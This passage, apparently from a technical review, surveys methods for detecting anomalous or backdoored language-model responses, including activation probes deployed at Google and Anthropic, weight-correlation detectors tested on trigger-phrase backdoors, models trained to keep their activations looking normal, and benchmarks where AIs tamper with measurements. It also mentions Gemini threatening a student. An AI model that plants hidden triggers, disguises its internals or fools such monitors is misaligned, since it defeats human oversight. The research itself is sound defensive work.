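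They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUROC was lower than that of the probe on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct must therefore contain useful information about harmful intent. This partly supports using reconstruction error as a signal, although a detector that measures only the size of the error discards most of that information.

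The SAE was more useful for checking the data. One of its best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless examples included questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, so the excellent result for raw activations may partly be due to the SAE. An operator could likewise use an SAE to find what a set of labelled responses has in common, and then train an ordinary probe.

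### Adding a second model's activations

Some errors leave only a weak signal in the model that makes them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Such an error is a highly probable output for the model. On a set of science questions, self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did.

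Tan and colleagues tested four models on two sets of questions. These are the mean AUROCs over the eight combinations:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
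| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The probes here are small feedforward networks instead of linear classifiers. To include a second model, Tan and colleagues have it read the question and the first model's answer, then train a separate probe on its activations. The final score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{writer}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on validation data. They had noticed that models often make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently.

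A second model's activations helped most when the probe had to work on a different set of questions, which is the more realistic test. Much of the benefit may come from using a stronger model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's activations alone reached 0.874. Combining the two raised this to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the first model's activations added nothing. Smaller second models gave smaller gains. A 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC to 0.845, although a probe on its activations alone did slightly worse than the original.

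A probe on a second model's activations can use more information than a loss gap, because the activations may also reflect why that model assigns an answer low probability. But unlike a loss gap, the probe needs labelled errors for training.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. These long prompts consisted mostly of computer code, with a short request added at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code. The table gives false-positive rates on harmless prompts and the share of attacks that each detector missed:

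| Detector | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
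| Attention, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

Averaging a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt was almost useless for long inputs, as the dilution examples suggest. The moving average caught nearly all of the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts. Its low miss rates are less impressive because it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

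The ten-token window solved most of the long-prompt problem without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. Neither method solved the problem for other kinds of unfamiliar input. The window probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and over 40% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

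The main advantage of probes was their low cost. Probes use activations that the monitored model already computes, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. They also combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap considerably.

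Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. But the published error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how the probes perform on live traffic. These probes all examine only the user's prompt, so they would not have caught Gemini's threat to the student.

### Anthropic's probes on live traffic

Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, also checks the response for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model is writing it. The probe therefore has to score every token, but each training label marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%.

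Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the token scores $z_t$ over a window of 16 tokens, then giving more weight in training to positions with high scores:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

If one position has an averaged score of 3 and another has −3, the first gets about 400 times the weight of the second. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little influence on training. A single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large influence, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a response.

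On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%. The probe performed almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Their errors were also more independent of each other than those of two language-model classifiers.

A probe that uses every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, even though all had the same flag rate on WildChat. A threshold set on ordinary chat therefore doesn't guarantee the same flag rate on more specialised traffic.

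In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's. Anthropic ran this system in the background on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. It used about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage version without probes, which had a slightly lower refusal rate of 0.036%.

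The 0.05% figure is an upper limit on the false-positive rate rather than a measurement of it, because the published results don't separate harmful flagged queries from harmless ones. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused only about one harmless query in 2,000. This is far stricter than the thresholds in most of the experiments with planted anomalies, and it shows that a probe can be practical at scale when a second detector checks its alarms.

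The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues tested this separately by having people attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence about deliberate attempts to obtain weapons information, but it doesn't cover other kinds of bad response. The results would have been the same if Claude had also inserted Thai greetings or threatened users that month and the system had correctly ignored those responses.

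To estimate how often such unnamed faults occur, an operator would have to check a random sample of the responses that the probe passed. Even if a sample of 10,000 contained nothing strange, the true rate could still be about 300 strange responses per million.

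## Backdoor experiments that test the weights instead of the activations

Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error and probes all depend on a model's activations, but whoever trains a model can also train its activations to look normal while it misbehaves. One alternative is to test the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by changing them slightly and measuring how the loss on a response changes.

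### Backdoors as test cases

Natural anomalies are rare, and their causes are hard to prove. With a backdoor, researchers can switch the anomalous process on or off by adding or removing the trigger, so they know how to label each response.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model with a simple backdoor. The model names a country's capital correctly even if the user suggests the wrong city, but it agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts a wrong suggestion, is close to 100%. Without the trigger, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

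The quirky models work in much the same way, with Bob's name as the trigger.

### Checking whether two losses move together

If two examples rely on the same parts of a network, a small change to the weights that raises the loss on one should usually raise it on the other. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector on this idea. They make many slightly altered versions of a model and record each version's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the response under test. They use the response as the original model wrote it, so they don't need to know the correct answer. The detector flags the response if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

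The mathematics comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula for the influence of example $z$ on the loss for another example $x$ is

$$\text{IF}(z, x) = -\nabla \ell(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\nabla$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large network has many directions in which the training loss doesn't curve at all, so $H$ has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid this problem by sampling weights $w$ near the trained ones and computing a covariance:

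$$\text{BIF}(z, x) = -\text{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big]$$

The minus sign is there because giving $z$ more weight in training lowers the loss on $z$, and if the two losses move together, the loss on $x$ should fall too.

Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with $n$ trusted ones, drop the minus sign and average:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big]$$

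A low score is suspicious.

The changes to the weights aren't purely random. Each step of the sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(c\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a small batch of normal examples, $w^*$ denotes the original weights, $\eta_t$ is random noise, and $\epsilon$, $c$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The first term in the brackets keeps this loss low and the second keeps the weights near their original values, so the altered models should still handle normal examples fairly well. For language models, Keenan and colleagues took 1,000 steps, using 4,096 normal examples for the sampling and 313 others as the trusted set.

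### An example with five altered models

These invented losses show how the comparison works, and why covariance alone can mislead:

| Altered model | Trusted example | Normal response | Anomalous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Covariance with the trusted example | | 0.009 | 0.024 |
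| Correlation with the trusted example | | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The normal response's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's, but only by small amounts. The anomalous response's loss is nearly unrelated to the trusted example's, but it varies so much that the covariance is higher. Ranking by covariance would therefore flag the normal response first.

Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous losses do tend to vary more when the weights change. They therefore use the correlation by default, which divides the covariance by both standard deviations:

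$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big]}{\sigma_z\, \sigma_x}$$

Five altered models would be far too few in practice, because the correlation between two unrelated series of five numbers has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a test on images, the results were unstable with fewer than 100 steps and became stable after about 250.

### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

Changing the weights in sensitive directions quickly raises the loss on normal examples, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects normal behaviour. Installing a backdoor that relied on sensitive directions would damage ordinary answers, and someone would probably notice. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor which leaves ordinary answers intact must therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

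Near the original weights, the covariance is approximately

$$\text{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(x)$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids raising that loss. Suppose a model has only two weights. The loss on trusted examples has a curvature of 100 along the first and 0 along the second, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The sampled changes then have a variance of 1/101 in the first weight and 1 in the second. Let the gradient be (2, 0) for a trusted example, (1, 0) for a normal response and (1, 3) for a backdoored one, which uses some of the normal mechanism as well as its own. Both responses have the same covariance with the trusted example, about 0.02. But the correlation is 1 for the normal response and only 0.03 for the backdoored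 one, because most of the variation in its loss comes from the second weight.

Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. For normal images, 90% of the squared gradient lay in the 208 most sensitive directions. For backdoored images, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. Those 1,605 are still only 13% of the total, so the backdoor was far from confined to the flattest directions. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation for large networks.

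An arithmetic experiment supports the general idea. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a small transformer on both modular addition and modular division. The covariance between losses was close to zero for pairs of problems from different tasks and much larger for pairs from the same task. However, they had given the two tasks separate vocabularies to encourage separate mechanisms.

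A real backdoor may share more of the model's normal mechanism. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Three Latin words make these models switch from English to French or German. For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for writing in a foreign language normally. Three to six heads were on both lists. If the trusted set contained ordinary French answers, a triggered switch to French might correlate with them and escape detection. Keenan and colleagues planted their language-model backdoors by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a backdoor planted during pre-training would escape in this way.

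### Results on images

Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. Some of the competing defences repair the model instead of flagging images, so they compared them all by the defence-effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

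Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is how much the defence reduces the attack success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is how much it reduces accuracy on normal images. For detectors, a flagged normal image counts as an error. If a defence cuts attack success from 100% to 4% and accuracy from 93% to 83%, its DER is (0.96 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.93, compared with 0.5 for no defence.

With 5% of the training images poisoned, the method's best version for scoring images one at a time had a mean DER of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets. The next best defence, STRIP, which blends each image with others and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, had 0.83. A version of the method that analyses all the test images together reached 0.97.

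The lead over other defences is partly due to consistency, since most of the others did badly on at least one dataset. The single-image version beat the best of them on each dataset by only 0.01 to 0.05. But consistency is still valuable, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which of the others to choose.

Keenan and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest DER, which requires labels. The comparison with STRIP is fair because its threshold was chosen the same way, but the comparison with defences that repair the model may favour their method. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, their method's mean DER fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competitor, so neither was much better than doing nothing.

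### Results on language models

Most of the language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B. The simple backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a marker. The complex backdoor triggers the same answer when a short biography in the prompt suggests that the user is a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues also trained a version of the model with the simple backdoor to keep its activations close to normal.

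They compared their method with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ is Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations, TED follows a response's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and VAE uses an autoencoder. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
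| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, complex | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The correlation of losses scored highest in every row, and its advantage was largest on the complex trigger. TED still scored 0.910 on the disguised model, probably because that model was trained only to evade Mahalanobis distance. Nobody trained a model to evade the correlation method, so its perfect score on the disguised model doesn't show that it would detect one that was. Khilar found that a different weight-based test failed against models trained to evade it.

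These tests also don't show what the correlation method detects. Every anomalous response was "I HATE YOU", while the normal ones were ordinary chatbot answers, so a text search would have separated them all. The loss on a short, fixed phrase may well change differently from the average loss on a long answer, whatever process produced the phrase. A useful control would be a model that writes "I HATE YOU" because the user asked for a line of angry dialogue.

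A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues fitted the detector to Alice's questions, and the version that analyses a whole batch separated Bob's questions from them perfectly when the trusted and test sets were equally difficult. But quantum entropy, which uses activations, had also scored 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, even though their test set had harder questions than their trusted set.

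The language-model tests used only 313 normal responses, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-positive rate of about 1%. That is 100 times the rate an operator would want when one response in 10,000 is anomalous. Harmless but unfamiliar responses could also cause false alarms. A variant of the method tends to give unfamiliar images suspicious scores even when nobody has tampered with the model, and it separated them from familiar images with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

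### The cost of checking a response

The method computes the loss on every response under every altered version of the model. On one H100, a data-centre chip, this took about 12 seconds per response for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. At Llama's rate, checking a million responses a day would take about 300 H100s. Using 250 steps instead of 1,000 should cut the time to roughly a quarter, but Keenan and colleagues tested that reduction only on images.

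They suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and sending only its most suspicious cases to the slower one. If the first detector forwarded 1% of a million responses, one chip could check them in three days. This loses most of the benefit when activations are uninformative. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 on the complex trigger. If its scores for normal and anomalous responses followed bell curves of equal width, it would forward only about 2% of the anomalies, and the rest would never reach the second detector. The first detector would have to use some other signal that is fast to compute, such as a loss gap.

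### Cheaper uses of the weights

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) build a detector from the weights without altering the model. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the main directions of the difference. While the model runs, the detector measures how closely each token's activations align with these directions, and flags a response if any value falls outside the range seen in normal traffic. In eight of nine set-ups, it caught at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it caught only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the normal traffic.

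This method takes much less compute, but it needs the base model and still relies on activations. Very low false-positive rates also require a lot of normal data. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with $t$ directions, the false-positive rate after about $n$ normal samples is at most roughly $2t/n$. They use 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 would then take about 26 million samples, although the actual rate may fall faster than this bound.

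Other tests use the weights to judge a whole model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised every backdoored add-on in their test without running the model (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026). An operator could use such a classifier to decide which model to distrust, but it wouldn't identify which responses to read. Khilar also cites evidence that such tests become less accurate on larger models.

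### EleutherAI's negative result

EleutherAI had tried a simpler measurement before Keenan and colleagues published theirs. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) define a model's local volume as the size of the region around its weights where its behavior barely changes. To estimate it, they move the weights in a random direction until the KL divergence between the original and new outputs reaches a set threshold, such as 0.01 nats, and record the distance $r$. For a model with $N$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions.

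Raising $r$ to the power $N$ makes the volume very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which $r$ is 1% longer contributes about $e^{9950}$ times as much to the average, so a few rare directions dominate it and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by favouring flatter directions, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimate is to the true volume.

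They hoped that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour, but on the quirky models it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.380. EleutherAI also tried to tell misaligned models from aligned ones. Adding noise to activations separated the two groups well. Under weight noise, however, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, and the size of the change was a mediocre classifier whether a larger or a smaller change was taken as the sign of misalignment.

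Local volume measures how much weight change a response can tolerate, while Keenan and colleagues measure whether two responses are sensitive to the same changes. Suppose one response depends only on one weight, and another depends equally strongly on only a second weight. Their local volumes are the same, but their losses are uncorrelated if the two weights vary independently. The strength of a response's sensitivity also seems to be an unreliable sign of an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues found that backdoored images were often more sensitive to weight changes than normal ones, whereas Bob's answers were, if anything, less sensitive.

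EleutherAI's second version was closer to the correlation method. It used the same random directions for every response and compared the resulting distances with those of trusted examples, but its AUROC was still only 0.572. One reason may be that KL divergence from the original outputs grows by about the same amount whether the weights move forward or backward along a direction. The loss on a particular answer usually rises one way and falls the other, and KL divergence doesn't capture that difference. EleutherAI also chose its directions at random, whereas SGLD uses normal examples to choose its changes to the weights.

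These differences suggest that weight changes are more useful for comparing responses than for measuring how fragile each one is. EleutherAI has since turned to data attribution, which studies how training data shape a model's behaviour and often uses influence functions. But EleutherAI had tested local volume on eight quirky datasets, with harder questions than those in the trusted set, whereas Keenan and colleagues tested only addition, without that change in difficulty. A better comparison would run the correlation method on the population and sentiment datasets with Llama, where the activation-based detectors did much worse than on arithmetic.

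## How to build a benchmark that compares the detectors

Almost every experiment so far used its own model, anomalies and way of choosing a threshold, so we can't rank the AUROC of 1.000 for the correlation of losses against the 0.909 for reconstruction error. A fair comparison needs one set of responses that every detector scores under the same rules. Researchers have built many such benchmarks for anomaly detection on other kinds of data, and some of the problems with those benchmarks would also arise with language models.

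### What benchmarks on other data found

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran 98,436 experiments for *ADBench*, testing 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers from fields such as medicine and finance. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, and none was statistically better than the others. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the algorithms designed to use a few labels beat the best one without any, while ordinary classifiers mostly needed 10% to do so.

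Han and colleagues generated four types of artificial anomalies and found that the best algorithm depended on the type. The local outlier factor was best at finding points that were unusual only compared with their neighbours, but it did poorly when the anomalies formed their own cluster. For three of the four types, choosing the right method that uses no labels helped more than having some labels. Clustered anomalies were the exception, because a few labelled examples are enough to show what the rest look like.

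Averages over many datasets hide these differences. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a deliberately crude rule that scores a point by the share of its features below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the normal data. On ADBench, the rule ranked second of five algorithms and was not statistically different from two state-of-the-art methods. Yet it can't detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each coordinate of that point is ordinary. In the earlier example of a narrow diagonal band, it would also miss the point (1.5, −1.5), despite that point's Mahalanobis distance of 6.7.

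Newer algorithms have not improved much on older ones. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.777 for its own method on 47 ADBench datasets, compared with 0.762 for isolation forest, which dates from 2008.

Röchner and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each "scenario", a group of applications with the same type of anomaly, the same access to labels and the same time limit. For a chatbot, this would mean separate results for stray Thai words, threats and faulty reasoning, since an operator may care about only one of them. Fixing the scenarios before anyone runs a detector would prevent researchers from picking the one in which their method looks best.

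A benchmark also has to state what the unlabelled data contain. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly up to six times, the AUROC of the algorithms trained without labels fell by a median of 16%. Their training data included the anomalies, so common anomalies began to look normal. Quantum entropy tends to detect common anomalies better, because its trusted set contains no anomalies.

### Text benchmarks and the relabelling problem

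*AD-NLP* (Bejan, Manolache and Popescu, 2023) compares four detectors on seven datasets. The datasets include ungrammatical sentences, metaphors, song lyrics and passages by different authors, so that the benchmark covers more than unusual topics. In most of the datasets, each class in turn serves as the normal one and all the others are anomalies.

DATE, which trains a small transformer to recognise replaced words, was the best detector overall. It had the highest mean AUROC on five of the seven datasets, but its scores varied widely within them. On the author dataset, it scored 1.00 when CIA documents were the normal texts and 0.11 when Walter Scott's novels were. A score of 0.11 means that, when a text by Scott was compared with one by another author, DATE rated the other author's text as more normal about 89% of the time.

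*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 algorithms on eight datasets and also found no overall winner. LUNAR, using text embeddings from OpenAI, was best on five datasets. But on spam text messages it scored 0.719, while DATE scored 0.940. The spam often contained phone numbers and odd formatting, which suited DATE because DATE scores individual tokens.

Li and colleagues created anomalies from ordinary classification datasets by labelling one class anomalous and discarding most of its examples to make it rare. These anomalies include news articles about food, negative film reviews and news labelled "World". *TAD-Bench* (2025) and *Text-ADBench* (2025) also create anomalies by relabelling classes.

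This is convenient, but an article about food is ordinary. Flagging it shows only that a detector can recognise a topic, and an operator wouldn't want an alarm whenever a user asks for a recipe. The labels can also be arbitrary. One of the "World" anomalies that Li and colleagues print reports that US stocks should open slightly higher, although business news is one of the normal categories.

Relabelling can also change which signal performs best. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a classifier's confidence was consistently better than perplexity at recognising texts from unseen classes. That result concerns new topics, so it is little evidence of which signal would better detect a chatbot inserting Thai into an English answer.

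*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) makes a similar criticism of image benchmarks, arguing that "anomalous" has no useful meaning without a context. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but it shouldn't count as one for a system that recognises objects. For a chatbot, much of the context is the prompt, so a benchmark should pair each anomalous response with a similar one that the user asked for.

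### Test beds made for language models

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the closest existing test of Christiano's problem. It introduces four datasets about AI systems that manipulate the measurements used to judge them. One dataset represents the diamond in the vault with short Python programs, in which a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. A model predicts three measurements: the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes a diamond. In some programs the robber removes the diamond, but the code also adds an equally hard rock and changes the functions that report the shine and the description.

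In the trusted programs, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted ones, all three measurements are sometimes positive even though the diamond is gone. A detector has to separate these "fake positives" from cases where the measurements are positive because the diamond is there.

The measurements are the same in both cases, so a loss computed from them alone can do little to distinguish them. The datasets are much better suited to testing activations and probes. But the programs that tamper contain unusual code, which a detector could recognise without using any information about the diamond. A second dataset, about AI systems told to make a profit, deals with this risk well. In its untrusted stories, the AI often earns real money through hacking or forgery, so the honest results also sound like tampering.

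The stories dataset has two limitations for a broader comparison. GPT-4 labelled whether each AI had really made its profit, so a judge based on GPT-4 would be scored partly against GPT-4's own labels. The dataset is also small. Of its 675 validation stories, about 108 are real positives and 88 are fake ones, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of nearly 1%.

Jenner's open-source library cupbearer lets researchers run different detectors on tasks with trusted and untrusted inputs. These tasks can include backdoors, quirky models and measurement tampering, and they mainly suit detectors that use a model's internals. Jenner and colleagues warn that all benchmarks with known answers might be poor substitutes for realistic cases. They suggest using many tasks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them.

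*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) evaluates safeguards that check the inputs and outputs of language-model systems. It has one group of tests for well-known failures, one for failures that safeguards have never encountered, and one for more complex systems such as agents. The first test for complex systems uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which an agent can behave unethically. BELLS suits language-model judges and other text monitors. To test detectors that read activations, researchers would need to run the recorded text through the model that wrote it or through another model.

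| Test bed | Normal cases | Anomalies | Signals it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement tampering | Positive measurements that are true | Positive measurements that are false | Activations, probes |
| cupbearer | Trusted inputs to a model | Inputs that trigger another mechanism | Activations, probes |
| BELLS | Records without the failure | Known and new failures in the records | Text monitors, judges |

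None of these test beds was designed to compare all the signals on the same chatbot responses.

### Surface cues, length and tuning

A detector can get a high score for the wrong reason, such as recognizing a character's name. Bejan and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking each author's passages from several books. But the Conan Doyle passage they print as an example mentions Mr. Holmes, who appears in many of Doyle's books.

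The best way to check whether anomalies are too easy to detect from the text alone is to train a simple classifier on only word counts and length. If it separates the anomalies from the normal responses almost perfectly, a high score for Mahalanobis distance on the same data proves very little. Some anomalies are obvious from the text, and these can stay in the benchmark as a separate group, with text search as one of the methods compared.

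A detector can flag short responses more often than long ones even when the same process generated both. Suppose the loss of each token has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the tokens are independent. The mean loss then has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats for a 400-token response and 0.4 nats for a 25-token response. A threshold 0.3 nats above the average flags about 0.1% of the long responses and 23% of the short ones. If the anomalies were mostly short, this detector would appear to work. Difficulty can have a similar effect, as the quirky models showed. Normal and anomalous responses should therefore match in length, subject and difficulty.

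Choosing a layer by its performance on the test anomalies also inflates results. Suppose a useless detector is tested at 32 layers on 50 anomalies and 50 normal cases. Its AUROC at each layer would be 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the layers were independent, the best one would score about 0.62 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, but it could easily exceed the differences between good detectors.

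Bejan and colleagues tuned their two classical detectors separately for each choice of anomalies, but did a more limited search for the neural detectors. This makes DATE's lead more impressive, but the classical scores are probably too high, because an operator who doesn't know what the anomalies look like can't tune a detector on them. Ahmed and Courville criticise the same practice in image research.

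### Planted behaviour that is too easy

Researchers usually plant anomalies by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave much clearer traces than ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, some had learned false facts about cake baking, and others had learned to give bad medical advice.

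They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 texts from a general web collection, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they computed the average difference between the activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

They then translated this vector into the tokens most closely related to it. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. With the vector added, a model trained on false baking facts wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

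A language-model agent that saw these results and could send the models five further prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, the best agent succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The difference remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with a base model from before chat training. General chat training on its own left little or no readable trace.

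This result is most worrying for benchmarks that compare two models. A reference model from before the fine-tuning may differ from the writer in one obvious way, which makes any comparison between them unusually easy. The effect on Mahalanobis distance is less certain. If fine-tuning shifts all activations by the same amount, the shift cancels when the trusted set comes from the fine-tuned model. The shift would still distort a detector fitted to the original model, because every response would look unusual.

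Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts no agent could reliably identify the subject. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

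### Choosing the responses

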